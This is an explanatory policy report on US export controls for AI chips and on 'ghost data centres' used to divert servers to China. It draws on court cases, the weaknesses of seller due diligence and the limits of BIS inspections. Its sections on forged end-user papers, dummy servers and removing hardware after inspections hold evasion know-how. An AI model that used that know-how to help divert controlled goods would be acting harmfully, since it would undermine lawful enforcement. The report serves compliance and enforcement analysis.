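# Ghost data centres and audit evasion in AI chip exports

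## What the export rules require and how AI servers are sold

A ghost data centre, which some press reports call a "phantom data centre", is a site that a buyer presents as the place where advanced AI chips will run, although the chips are going somewhere else. Buyers do this because the United States bars the sale of its more capable AI servers to China without a licence. (An AI server is a computer built around several AI chips, usually eight, and sold as one unit.) A seller therefore has to know where its servers end up, but it mostly knows only what the buyer tells it. An intermediary, a company or broker that buys hardware and passes it on, can profit from this by ordering servers as a data-centre operator in, for example, Malaysia and reselling them to a customer in China who could not have bought them directly. This is legally called diversion, which means sending controlled goods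 to a place or user other than the authorised one.

### The licence rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces the controls. They cover chips above set levels of performance and any server that contains such chips. Most of the controlled chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind most used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200. The controls count Hong Kong as part of China, and BIS treats Macau the same way. BIS justifies the controls by saying that China uses such chips in military planning, autonomous weapons and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

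The first controls date from 7 October 2022. The BIS rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarised and tightened them a year later. Chinese companies had been able to buy through other countries, so BIS extended the licence requirement to more destinations and, from 17 November 2023, to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. Since then, a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm has needed a licence. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and to more goods made outside the United States, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

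On 15 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. BIS announced on 13 May, two days before enforcement was due to begin, that it would rescind the rule, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies into the same provision that BIS now declined to enforce, so sellers asked whether that requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

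The rules on direct sales to China loosened slightly in January 2026. Until then, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips there under a presumption of denial. Since 15 January, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has decided case by case on chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits.

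The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users. It must also certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from eight countries and territories, including China. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples from every shipment before the shipment leaves the country.

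That test establishes what the chips are, but not where they go afterwards. The relaxed rule also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial remains if someone ships an H200 to China from a third country or sells it to a Chinese-owned company abroad, so the change did not legalise the route through Southeast Asia.

The rules changed again on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally removed the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. It also restricted remote rental of chips. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access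 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies with headquarters or a parent in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. At the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, that is about 570 chips, or some 70 servers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on GPU Remote Access* (2026), the computing power of linked data centres is added together.

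These rules are current as of early December 2026 but may change soon, as BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. BIS is still adding individual companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties who may receive controlled goods only under licence. On 23 November it added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Three of them have "Megaspeed" in their names, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026).

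### From Nvidia to the declared user

An eight-chip server declared for a data centre in Malaysia can pass through several companies before it reaches a customer. Nvidia designs the chips and sells them to a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which builds the machine. The server maker can sell it directly to the final customer or to a distributor. There are only a few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that they rarely deal with final customers. They sell through resellers, which are smaller firms scattered across many countries. The reseller then sells the server to the declared end user, the party that will supposedly hold or operate it.

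Each of these parties keeps different records. The exporter has the purchase order, the commercial invoice, the customer's statement of who will use the server and for what, and the licence if there is one. Before the goods leave, the exporter or its freight forwarder must also file the shipment details electronically with the US government, and BIS and the customs service can consult them. The carrier has tracking data and the air waybill or bill of lading, which describes the cargo and names the parties to the shipment. The warehouse or data centre that took delivery has the receiving reports and inventory logs, if anyone keeps them.

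The records become less complete as a server changes hands. US filings show total exports over the years but cannot show which servers are in a building today. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although BIS requires them, with reports twice a year, from data centres in its "validated end user" programme. Once a foreign reseller owns the server, that reseller holds the papers that would show where it goes next, and US investigators may need another government's help to see them. Avellar and Grunewald think it infeasible to follow every chip this way. They would use document tracing mainly to confirm that US companies and their subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

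A short sales chain does not rule out diversion either. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, two of them senior figures at the company. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, ordered servers from the manufacturer without going through a distributor or reseller. The servers, often assembled in the United States, allegedly went to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then to China. If the charges are right, Company-1 was an intermediary that false records named as the end user.

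In another case, the first buyer was inside the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes charges against four people who allegedly bought Nvidia GPUs through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled a property deal, and exported them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say more than $3.89 million came from China to fund the scheme.

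### Knowledge, red flags and liability after resale

Whether a seller has broken the law in such a case depends largely on what it knew. The regulatory definition of "knowledge", quoted by the law firm MassPoint, covers certainty, near-certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true or will become true. Investigators may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Without this rule, sellers would be safest asking nothing. Under it, a compliance officer who suspects that a customer's warehouse is empty gains no protection by cancelling a visit to avoid finding out.

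A seller must inquire further when it sees a red flag, meaning a sign of possible diversion. BIS has long published a general list of red flags in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, and in May 2025 it added eleven specific to AI chips in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Several concern the customer's history, such as having bought no such chips before October 2022 or sharply increasing its purchases after that date. Others concern addresses, such as a large order for delivery to a private home, an unknown installation site, or an end user whose office turns out to be a law firm or a virtual office. A customer with almost no presence online is also a red flag, as is a consignee in an unrelated trade. The last two on the list bear most directly on ghost data centres. They apply when a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power,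 cooling and floor space to run the servers, or when a company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

BIS recommends that sellers get a written attestation from the data centre on the first of these points, and that they visit the site or send an independent auditor. A customer's refusal to answer may itself be a red flag. In practice, a seller with open questions can impose a compliance hold, which stops shipments to the customer until the seller has answers. If, after inquiring, the seller knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, it must not go ahead with the sale.

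Avellar and Grunewald read the current rules to mean that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert them. That gives an intermediary a reason to supply plausible paperwork and a seller with sales targets a reason to accept it.

The intermediary remains liable wherever it is because, as the US government puts it, "the law follows the goods". A Malaysian firm that ships a controlled server to China without a licence breaks US law even if no American takes part. This holds even if the chip was made outside the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. For advanced chips, the rule applies worldwide. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but criminal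 cases go through the Justice Department, which must first get custody of the defendant. One of the three men in the Super Micro case, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

### Why a buyer in Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore or Taiwan is useful

During the alleged diversions in both cases, from 2023 to 2025, BIS did not enforce a destination-based licence requirement for any of these four places. A seller needed a licence for a customer there only if the customer had a Chinese headquarters or parent, or if the seller knew of a prohibited use. The first shipment could therefore look entirely lawful without any official reviewing a licence application, and the seller's own inquiries were the main obstacle to diversion. The onward shipment to China did need a licence, but it began in a country where US agencies have few staff and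 no police powers.

Since 19 November 2026, sales and re-exports to Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore have needed a licence, as have transfers within each country. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A local operator in Malaysia must now satisfy BIS as well as the seller. It is too early to say how closely BIS will examine the applications.

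Taiwan is not among the five countries, so a server can still go to an ordinary Taiwanese customer without a licence, subject to the worldwide rules on Chinese ownership and remote access. The Taiwanese government is tightening its own law. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the economics ministry plans to align its regulations with the US foreign direct product rule so that the island does not become a loophole. The Tom's Hardware headline *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gives the prospective penalty.

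### What a check can test, and what a ghost data centre can fake

Avellar and Grunewald sort checks by whether they verify the chips' location, the user's identity, or the use. An inspector who counts a hundred genuine servers in a hall outside Kuala Lumpur has established where those servers are on that day. Someone would still have to check company registers to learn whether the company that runs the hall has a Chinese parent, and examine its contracts and usage records to learn whether a customer in China is training a model on the servers remotely. Any one of these facts can trigger a licence requirement on its own.

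A ghost data centre is used to lie about where AI chips are, and usually about who is using them. It comes in three forms, which differ in how much the deceiver has to build.

The cheapest kind of ghost data centre exists only on paper. The buyer supplies an address, a contract and perhaps an attestation, but there is no working facility. This can satisfy a seller who checks only documents, but one competent visit exposes it.

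In the second form, the buyer stocks a real building with dummy servers, which are non-working replicas of the machines that have already left. Prosecutors allege that this happened in the Super Micro case. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers may not notice the replicas, but switching one on would reveal that it doesn't work.

In the third and most expensive form, the operator of a working data centre with genuine servers removes the hardware after the inspection and sends it elsewhere. The public evidence for this comes from a press report, not a criminal charge. Even a thorough inspection cannot catch the deception, because the servers are real and in place at the time. Catching it would take a second visit at a time the operator could not predict, or some way to track the chips between visits. BIS carries out end-use checks, which are government checks that goods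 will go or have gone to the declared user for the declared purpose. Those made after delivery are called post-shipment verifications. Their value against this form of ghost data centre depends on when they happen and whether inspectors return.

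## How a buyer passes the paper checks before a sale

Before shipping AI servers, a seller runs a know-your-customer check to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and whether its order makes sense. The seller may examine company records, a signed statement of who will use the servers, the buyer's line of business, a lease for the site and earlier purchases. The buyer supplies most of this evidence, and much of it can be genuine and still prove little. A properly registered company may have no staff, and a real lease may cover a hall that will never hold the servers.

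### Hao Global's purchases from Lenovo

The best-documented false statements to a seller come from the case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman. He and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

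The Wire China, a business magazine about China, reconstructed the purchases from the plea agreement and other court documents. In October 2024 Hao Global, which the magazine describes as a shell company, bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. (A baseboard is the circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs inside an AI server.) Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States. If that had been true, Lenovo would have needed no export licence, because a sale between two companies inside the United States is not an export. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, and within weeks a courier had flown the boards from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

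In a second order, five times as large, Hsu agreed to buy 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s for $55.6 million. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. This time he falsely named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents intercepted the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February, when Hsu tried to export them.

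Hao Global kept collecting GPUs from the same supplier. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS special agent's affidavit against another defendant, describes a pickup that the company scheduled for 14 March. If Lenovo knew by then that BIS had stopped the February load, it had strong grounds for a compliance hold.

The $160 million total includes attempted exports, although CyberScoop reported it as the value of chips Hao Global had sold to Chinese businesses. It also matches the value of Hsu's initial agreement to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from Lenovo. Fox puts the actual purchases at "at least $60 million", and the two orders described above total $66.4 million and at most 2,880 GPUs.

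The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo told the magazine that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and that it had cooperated fully with the authorities. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. The answer depends on what Lenovo's staff asked for beyond Hsu's word, and that information is not public.

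The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over related shipments. Both have pleaded not guilty.

### Company records and ownership

A company register can prove that a company exists, when it was set up and what address it gave, but not that it does any business. In the Gong and Yuan investigation, export filings named a Colorado company as the exporter of several shipments of "adapters", which agents suspected were disguised GPUs. When agents went to the company's address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, which a phone call to the building might also have revealed. Fox adds that agents found no valid bank account or business activity, and that the contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

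To apply the rule on Chinese-owned customers, a seller also has to know who owns the buyer. A share register identifies the legal owner, but someone else may be in control. On paper, for instance, one individual owns all of Fortune Global, but The Wire China linked the company to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company that specialises in data centres. Fortune Global's website registration used a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. These facts don't prove that Shengda controls Fortune Global, but they would justify further questions, and both were available from open sources.

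Even a thorough ownership check on Hao Global would not have led Lenovo straight to Fortune Global, because Hao Global belonged to a Texas resident and the Chinese customers supplied money. Both BIS affidavits in the case, the second by O'Neill (2025) in *Criminal Complaint*, describe this arrangement as the use of "straw purchasers", people or companies that buy in their own name for someone else. They also state that some of the money from China reached Hao Global through front companies. A register of shareholders will not reveal such a buyer, but a seller can find one by asking where its money comes from.

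A Chinese-owned company based in the United States can also buy chips there without the sale being an export. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese owners, some of which leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether such a lease or resale needs a licence depends partly on who owns the new customer, and the original seller may never deal with that customer.

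### The end-user statement

In an end-user statement, the buyer declares who will hold the servers and for what purpose, and usually promises not to pass them on. If the promise turns out to be false, the signed document gives prosecutors proof that the buyer made it, and helps an honest seller show that it was deceived. But the seller has only the buyer's word for where the servers will go unless it contacts the named user independently.

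Several cases involve a borrowed or invented user. The Department of Justice alleges that three people named Zheng, Kelly and English used the names of Thai companies to order servers that they meant to send to China. In October 2023 English, claiming to act for one of these companies, allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip, from a California hardware company for about $170 million. The attempted purchases appeared to have failed by February 2024, according to The Daily Signal's account of the complaint. In the Super Micro case, the Department of Justice alleges that Company-1's own executives helped prepare the false records.

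Fox alleges that the network around Fortune Global declared customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand because sales to them would not require a BIS licence. The false name therefore satisfied the seller and kept the order away from a licensing officer. Under the November 2026 rule, an order naming a Thai customer would now ordinarily go to BIS.

Singapore has prosecuted such statements as fraud against the seller. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, with deceiving server suppliers about who would finally receive the machines. K. Shanmugam, then minister for home affairs and law, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia, and that the servers might contain Nvidia chips. Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million. To convict the men, they must prove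 that the supplier was lied to, but not that anyone broke US export law or where the servers ended up. The case is separate from Singapore's investigation of the computing company Megaspeed over "potential false declarations", described in Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The largest recent US case against an individual seller also involves alleged false paperwork. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the 38-year-old owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a three-count indictment accusing him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. A federal prosecutor said that Lui had used false papers and shipments through third countries, and an FBI official alleged that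 he had sold the technology to the Chinese government. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that the alleged route ran through Malaysia and Singapore and that Lui could face up to 20 years in prison. The charges are unproven. The announcement describes the false paperwork only in general terms, so the case is better evidence of the scale of alleged smuggling than of how particular checks fail.

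### Line of business and purchase history

A seller can check a buyer's accounts, staff, website and existing customers for evidence that it rents out computing power or trains models, and so has a reason to own AI servers. Janford Realtor, the supposed property company in the Florida indictment of November 2025, should have failed this check immediately.

The Justice Department alleges that the supplier was part of the conspiracy. Two of the four defendants owned and controlled Janford. A third, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied Nvidia GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama, knowing that they were for illegal export. If that is true, a check of Janford by Raymond's company would have been worthless, because Raymond already knew what the GPUs were for. A manufacturer or distributor further up the chain would have seen an order from an electronics company, which is an ordinary customer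 for GPUs. To notice anything unusual, it would have had to ask who that company was selling to.

Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved four exports. The first two allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The assistant attorney general for national security said that the defendants had falsified paperwork and created fake contracts. The defendants had been charged but not convicted when prosecutors announced the case.

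Earlier purchases are harder to invent than a business description, because the seller has its own records of them. Lenovo could see in its files that Hao Global's orders went from $10.8 million to $55.6 million in about three months. But a completed order also makes a customer look reliable. Lenovo had shipped the first boards and been paid, so unless it asked for proof that the declared user had installed them, its records would have shown a satisfactory sale.

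Splitting an order lets the seller check that one shipment has reached the user before sending the next. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to divide the $55.6 million purchase into three transactions. Lenovo could have held back the second until the supposed Thai user confirmed the arrival of the first 32 boards, which had not arrived because BIS had them.

### The vacant office of an approved Chinese company

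Government reviewers can depend on paperwork as much as sellers do. On 7 November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) into New Matrix, a Chinese firm that the Commerce Department had approved earlier that year to assemble H200 chips into servers. The Turkish edition is titled *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, and the Business Times republished the article in English as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

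New Matrix's listed address is in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing. The reporters found an unfinished shell there, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and a receptionist and a manager at the nearby property management office had no record of it. New Matrix was 17 months old and had left few traces online.

Chinese corporate records tied New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund that the United States had placed on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts who studied the records told the New York Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. The Taiwanese journalist 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, identifies the fund as Wise Road and stresses that the analysts' view is an inference, not an official finding. 彭 also notes that the Times wrote about another approved company, Maginfra,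 in September. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the addresses of two approved companies were empty offices.

A vacant office does not prove that anyone diverted chips, since a young company may register one address and work at another. New Matrix's approval was also for assembly inside China, so this was not a ghost data centre like those in Southeast Asia. The finding is still awkward for the Commerce Department, which had to review the companies for national security risks before the sales could go ahead. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the New York Times that she doubted whether the department or Nvidia was doing the due diligence needed to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms.

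Haste may be one explanation. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Some approvals went ahead over other agencies' objections, according to a summary of that report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sources are unnamed, and neither account links the pressure to New Matrix in particular.

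### Whether the declared site could run the servers

A buyer that claims to be the end user needs somewhere to run its servers, and a seller can estimate from the size of the order how much electricity that would take. In the Super Micro case, the Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At an illustrative $400,000 and 14 kilowatts per server, $510 million buys 1,275 servers, which need about 18 megawatts before cooling.

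Figures from court cases can replace the illustrative ones. The 750 servers allegedly ordered in a Thai company's name cost about $227,000 each. Fox lists H200 baseboards with eight chips rated at 700 watts each, so the chips on one board draw 5.6 kilowatts. A complete server draws more because it also has processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server, the DGX H100, at up to 10.2 kilowatts. At these figures, $510 million buys about 2,250 servers, which need between 12.6 and 23 megawatts.

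The same arithmetic gives the size of site that a single end user would have needed in three of the cases:

| Alleged purchases | Sum | Servers at about $227,000 | Power for the chips alone | Power for whole servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in a Thai company's name, October 2023 | $170 million | 750 | 4.2 MW | 7.7 MW |
| Servers in the Lui indictment | $300 million | about 1,320 | 7.4 MW | 13.5 MW |
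| Super Micro servers diverted in spring 2025 | $510 million | 2,250 | 12.6 MW | 23 MW |
| All of Company-1's purchases, 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion | about 11,000 | 62 MW | 112 MW |

The price is the least reliable input. It dates from 2023, and 150 of the 750 servers did not contain the controlled chip, so the same money would probably buy fewer of the more powerful machines in a later order. Each would also draw more power, which partly offsets the error. Across all three sets of figures, a million dollars' worth of servers needs roughly 25 to 45 kilowatts. A compliance officer can therefore reject an absurd claim without knowing the exact model. If a buyer has spent $510 million on servers and offers a site with two megawatts, most of the servers are going elsewhere.

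A lease is the first document to compare with the result. Data-centre leases often state the floor space, the starting date and how many kilowatts the landlord will supply. The seller should confirm these terms with the landlord, because a buyer can forge a lease, as prosecutors say Company-1 did. Even a genuine lease shows only that the buyer has a right to the space, and doesn't commit the buyer to put any particular server there.

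A power contract is better evidence of capacity, and the electricity company can confirm it. The contracted maximum has to cover cooling and other equipment as well as the servers. If these add 30 per cent, a site whose servers draw 23 megawatts needs a contract for about 30. After installation, monthly bills would show whether the site was drawing anything like that amount, but not which machines were using it.

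Satellite images can confirm that a building exists and was finished by the date the buyer says it can take delivery. An analyst can also look for a substation, backup generators and cooling equipment on a suitable scale. The analyst could rule out a site that is an empty field, but could not tell from the images who rents a large working data centre or what is in its racks.

All this evidence is better at disproving a claim than at proving one. A buyer may cite the same 20 megawatts to several sellers, and each would find the capacity sufficient for its own order. Small purchases also pass easily. Hao Global's 300 baseboards would have needed about three megawatts once built into complete servers, and Janford's 400 A100s would have filled only 50 eight-chip servers. Many commercial data centres could have housed either order. The power calculation is most useful for a buyer like Company-1,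 whose declared purchases over two years implied a site of some 60 to 110 megawatts.

### Enhanced checks and audits of the seller

An enhanced know-your-customer check relies as far as possible on evidence from people who gain nothing from the sale, rather than on the buyer's own papers. The seller gets ownership records directly from the register and looks for shared addresses, websites and staff. It independently finds contact details for the named end user and asks whether the order is real. It also asks the landlord about the lease and the electricity company about the supply, and finds out who is paying. In Hao Global's case, a call to the supposed Thai user could have exposed the second false statement. The payments were another clue because they came through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan, but Lenovo would have had to ask for Hao Global's bank records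 to see that.

Such checks take time and may lose the seller some sales. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that sellers should do more due diligence, but that trying to stop all smuggling would not be cost-effective. A sensible seller would reserve the most expensive inquiries for large orders and new customers. The small trading companies that, according to Grunewald, smuggle opportunistically alongside a legitimate business could then still get through.

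An audit examines the seller's own conduct. The auditor samples past orders and checks whether staff verified the end user, how they handled each red flag, and who released any held shipment. By comparing files, the auditor may also notice that several customers gave the same address or claimed the same data-centre capacity. The auditor should be independent of the sales staff and senior management. Prosecutors have charged senior figures at Super Micro, and Raymond allegedly ran the business that supplied Janford, so an internal review controlled by such people would offer little protection.

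Audits can improve the screening of buyers, but they do not track the hardware after the sale. Once the buyer owns the servers, the seller normally has no right to enter the building or see its records unless the contract grants one. Nvidia says it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, which may make a diverted server less useful but will not reveal where it is. Newsday reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users. This extends know-your-customer checks to the people who rent the chips, but these checks also rely on names entered on forms.

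Papers can also be created after the goods have moved. Fox alleges that after BIS detained GPUs and servers worth about $30 million from a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, Yuan and others worked on a false "compliance back-story" to get the goods released. Agents had found the shipment through information about pallets of GPUs bound for China, not by reviewing a customer file. They went to the warehouse and watched two men covering the Nvidia labels.

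## Who inspects the site, and how often

Someone has to visit the declared data centre to find out whether the servers reached it. BIS does this for the US government, visiting foreign buyers as part of its end-use checks. Sellers can also send their own staff or contractors, and some researchers want BIS to accredit private firms to make such visits.

### How BIS carries out a check

Besides post-shipment verifications, BIS makes pre-licence checks. While considering a licence application, it checks whether the proposed buyer is genuine. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure.

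Suppose a company near Kuala Lumpur has received 100 AI servers. An export compliance specialist, an analyst at BIS, searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes this one for a check. If a supervisor approves, the specialist asks the exporter for documents such as the invoice, the bill of lading and a description or photograph of the goods. The specialist also tells the foreign government, the company or both to expect a visit. An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government. For countries outside any officer's area, BIS sends special agents from the United States.

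The officer goes to the shipment's final destination, checks whether the goods can be accounted for, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings in a trip report. "Favourable" means the user is complying fully with the licence and the regulations. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company did not cooperate, could not be found or restricted access to its building. The specialist has five days after the visit to record the result, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

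US officials cannot force their way into a building in Malaysia, so they depend on the operator's cooperation and usually on the host government's. The inspector general's account gives no standard notice period, but an operator will normally know about a visit in advance, which gives a dishonest one time to prepare. The request for papers may also alert the seller's staff, which is a problem if some of them are involved in the evasion. Prosecutors allege that staff were involved in the Super Micro case, in which inspectors visited in August and December 2025.

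After an unfavourable result, the specialist must open an investigative lead, which can grow into a criminal or administrative case. The specialist must also put the company on an internal watch list, so that BIS looks harder at any licence application that names it. An unverified company goes on the watch list too, and BIS may add it to the Unverified List, a public register of foreign parties whose good faith it could not confirm. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government blocks a check, BIS waits 60 days before starting to add the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to the stricter Entity List.

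BIS can carry out a pre-licence check only when someone applies for a licence. Until 19 November 2026, an ordinary sale to a Malaysian or Thai customer did not require an application, so BIS could usually examine the buyer only after the servers had shipped. The new licence requirement lets officers visit the hall before the sale, while it is still empty, but they cannot tell then whether the buyer will keep the servers there.

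### How many checks BIS makes

BIS made 2,988 end-use checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 (October 2021 to September 2023), or about 1,500 a year, for all controlled goods and countries. During that time it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations, plus two agents who travelled from the United States. If the officers had made every check themselves, each would have made about 136 a year, or between two and three a week.

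Very few officers have covered the area where ghost data centres have allegedly appeared. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a March 2026 proposal by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, notes that a single officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That area includes four of the five countries covered by the November 2026 licence requirement. Grunewald thinks BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

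With so few visits, choosing the right ones matters a great deal. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at shipments up to 12 months old, and another at shipments up to five years old. Most of those interviewed did not know or use the official guidelines on which shipments to select.

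Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 38 (6 per cent) were unfavourable and 94 (14 per cent) unverified. BIS cites the combined figure of almost 20 per cent as evidence that its checks detect violations. These results cannot be applied to AI servers, because the checks covered different goods and specialists had picked the shipments for their risk. A rating also depends on what the officer believed, so a check will count as favourable if the officer mistakes a dummy server for a real one.

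The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS selected 62 shipments to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification in fiscal 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about one in every 10,000 exports. In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS had reasonably objected to this kind of comparison, because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and many, such as farm products, pose no security risk.

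The number of controlled servers would be a better basis for comparison. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 high-powered AI chips, with Commerce Department approval, to companies linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). At eight chips per server, that many chips would fill about 110,000 servers, and the count covers only one group of approved buyers.

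The number of checks per server can also be misleading, because an officer can see thousands of machines in one visit. How often inspectors return to each site is a more useful measure. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often.

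A simplified case shows why the number is so low. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 140 sites, and inspectors pick a site at random for each of the 420 visits they make in six months. The chance that they never pick a particular site is (139/140)⁴²⁰, or about 5 per cent. The estimate assumes that operators cannot predict the visits and that inspectors recognise replicas.

At Grunewald's rate, 879,000 chips would need about 740 inspections a year, half the number BIS carries out across all controlled products.

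### What happens after a failed check

BIS does not always act on the results it gets. Of the 38 unfavourable checks in the Russia audit, seven produced no investigative lead. Specialists never put 15 of the parties from the 94 unverified checks on the watch list, and added another 19 only after the inspector general asked about them. One addition took 706 days. In another case, the supposed final recipient of a shipment in Hong Kong did not answer the officer's request and had no premises there. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

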